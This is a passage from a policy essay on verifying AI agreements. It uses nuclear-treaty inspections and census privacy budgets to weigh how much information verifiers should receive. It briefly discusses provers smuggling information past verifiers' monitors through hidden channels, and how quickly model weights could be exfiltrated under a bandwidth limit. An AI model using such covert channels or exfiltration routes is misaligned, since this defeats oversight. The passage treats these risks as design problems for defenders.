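In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow reportedly offered a similar arrangement. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, describes an offer of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But on July 15 Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and they proposed a narrower ban that needed none. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

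Later agreements did set numerical limits. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. A research agreement could similarly set a separate quota for its more revealing questions.

### Statistical agencies' budgets

In 2021 the US Census Bureau set the privacy budget for the 2020 census data that states use to draw electoral districts. The total ε was 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. A trial version that spring had used 12.2, and officials raised the figure after users of the data asked for more accuracy. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 19.61 lets the odds about one person change by a factor of more than 300 million. This is a very weak worst-case guarantee, and the Bureau evidently gave more weight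 to the data's usefulness. A verifier that complained about inaccurate answers could push a leakage budget up in the same way.

Agencies also conserve access to confidential data by having researchers test their programs on synthetic data first. Opoku and Banahene describe a Census Bureau service that does this for survey data on income and program participation. Once the programs work, researchers ask the Bureau's staff to run them on the real data, and the staff review the output for disclosure before releasing it. The prover could likewise supply artificial logs on which the verifier tests its questions. Testing a badly worded question would then use none of the leakage budget, as long as the prover did not model the artificial logs too closely on its real ones.

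### How much leakage is tolerable

Cankaya sees "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier", because the verifier's own machines in the evaluation environment work directly on model weights, training data and customer data. Cankaya is much less strict about the prover smuggling information past the verifier's monitors, and aims to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second, which may be too slow for useful secret work.

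Rowstron accepts about 80 bits per session, which is safe for long secrets such as weights and keys. With one session a week, a verifier could receive up to 4,160 bits a year. That is far too little to copy a model, but more than enough to describe an architecture and a research plan.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, would deliberately make most of these secrets public. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* favors opening nearly all frontier AI research to the public, including code and algorithms, while keeping model weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items inside the data centers. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would help protect the weights by slowing theft, but it wouldn't rule theft out. The limit allows 8 million bits a second, as much as 100,000 of Rowstron's sessions. Someone who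 could use all of it undetected could copy a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in less than 12 days.

The main argument for the plan is that bad regulation is more dangerous than secret projects. Outsiders who can see the research can find mistakes in a company's safety claims, and companies have less reason to race for a better algorithm if competitors will see it immediately. The plan's acknowledged drawbacks are that algorithms would probably leak to covert projects, and that leading companies and much of the US government would dislike the idea. Its very rough estimates are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if only redacted reports and researchers could leave a secure site, and 14% if the researchers had to stay inside too.

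If those estimates are even roughly right, people will take far more information out of a lab than 20 bits of answers could. A lab whose staff can change jobs therefore gains little by disputing the last few bits of leakage about its research direction. The argument is weaker for military use, because fewer people may know about it and a single answer can reveal it.

A strict query menu also limits what inspectors can discover. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, describes preparing a report on whether AI companies might lose control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk. It could ask whether models used neuralese, and all four participating companies said no. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and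 had little chance of discovering problems it hadn't already thought of. The evaluator's friend compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

The METR evaluator would prefer full openness but considers it very hard to achieve, because it would destroy valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. The evaluator instead expects a more limited system of outside audits. In such a system, the menu could change once a year as the science improves. Each new version would need its own leakage review, and some of the budget should be reserved for unforeseen questions.

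The three positions differ mainly in which secrets they want to protect. Plan A also wants weights to be secure against hostile states, so it agrees with Cankaya about the largest secret but disagrees about algorithms. Governments that had agreed to share their research would have little use for a 20-bit budget, but they would probably need one if they meant to keep competing under a common speed limit.

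Daley doubts that any design can escape this bargaining. A prover that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it improves both detection and spying.

To slow the cycle, Daley calls for *filterability*. Designers would have to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. They would also have to test what leaks when the verifier repeats its queries and combines the answers with other data. In the running example, the parties could run the whole year's menu on many artificial logs with different secrets. One team of attackers would get the answers and public information about the lab, and another would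 get only the public information. The difference in how often the two teams guessed a secret correctly would show how much the answers helped.

Such a test can find a leak, but it can't show that a better attacker would fail. The parties would have to repeat it as AI improves, and start before their positions became fixed. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. AI would require much shorter cycles. Daley suggests these could start with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones.
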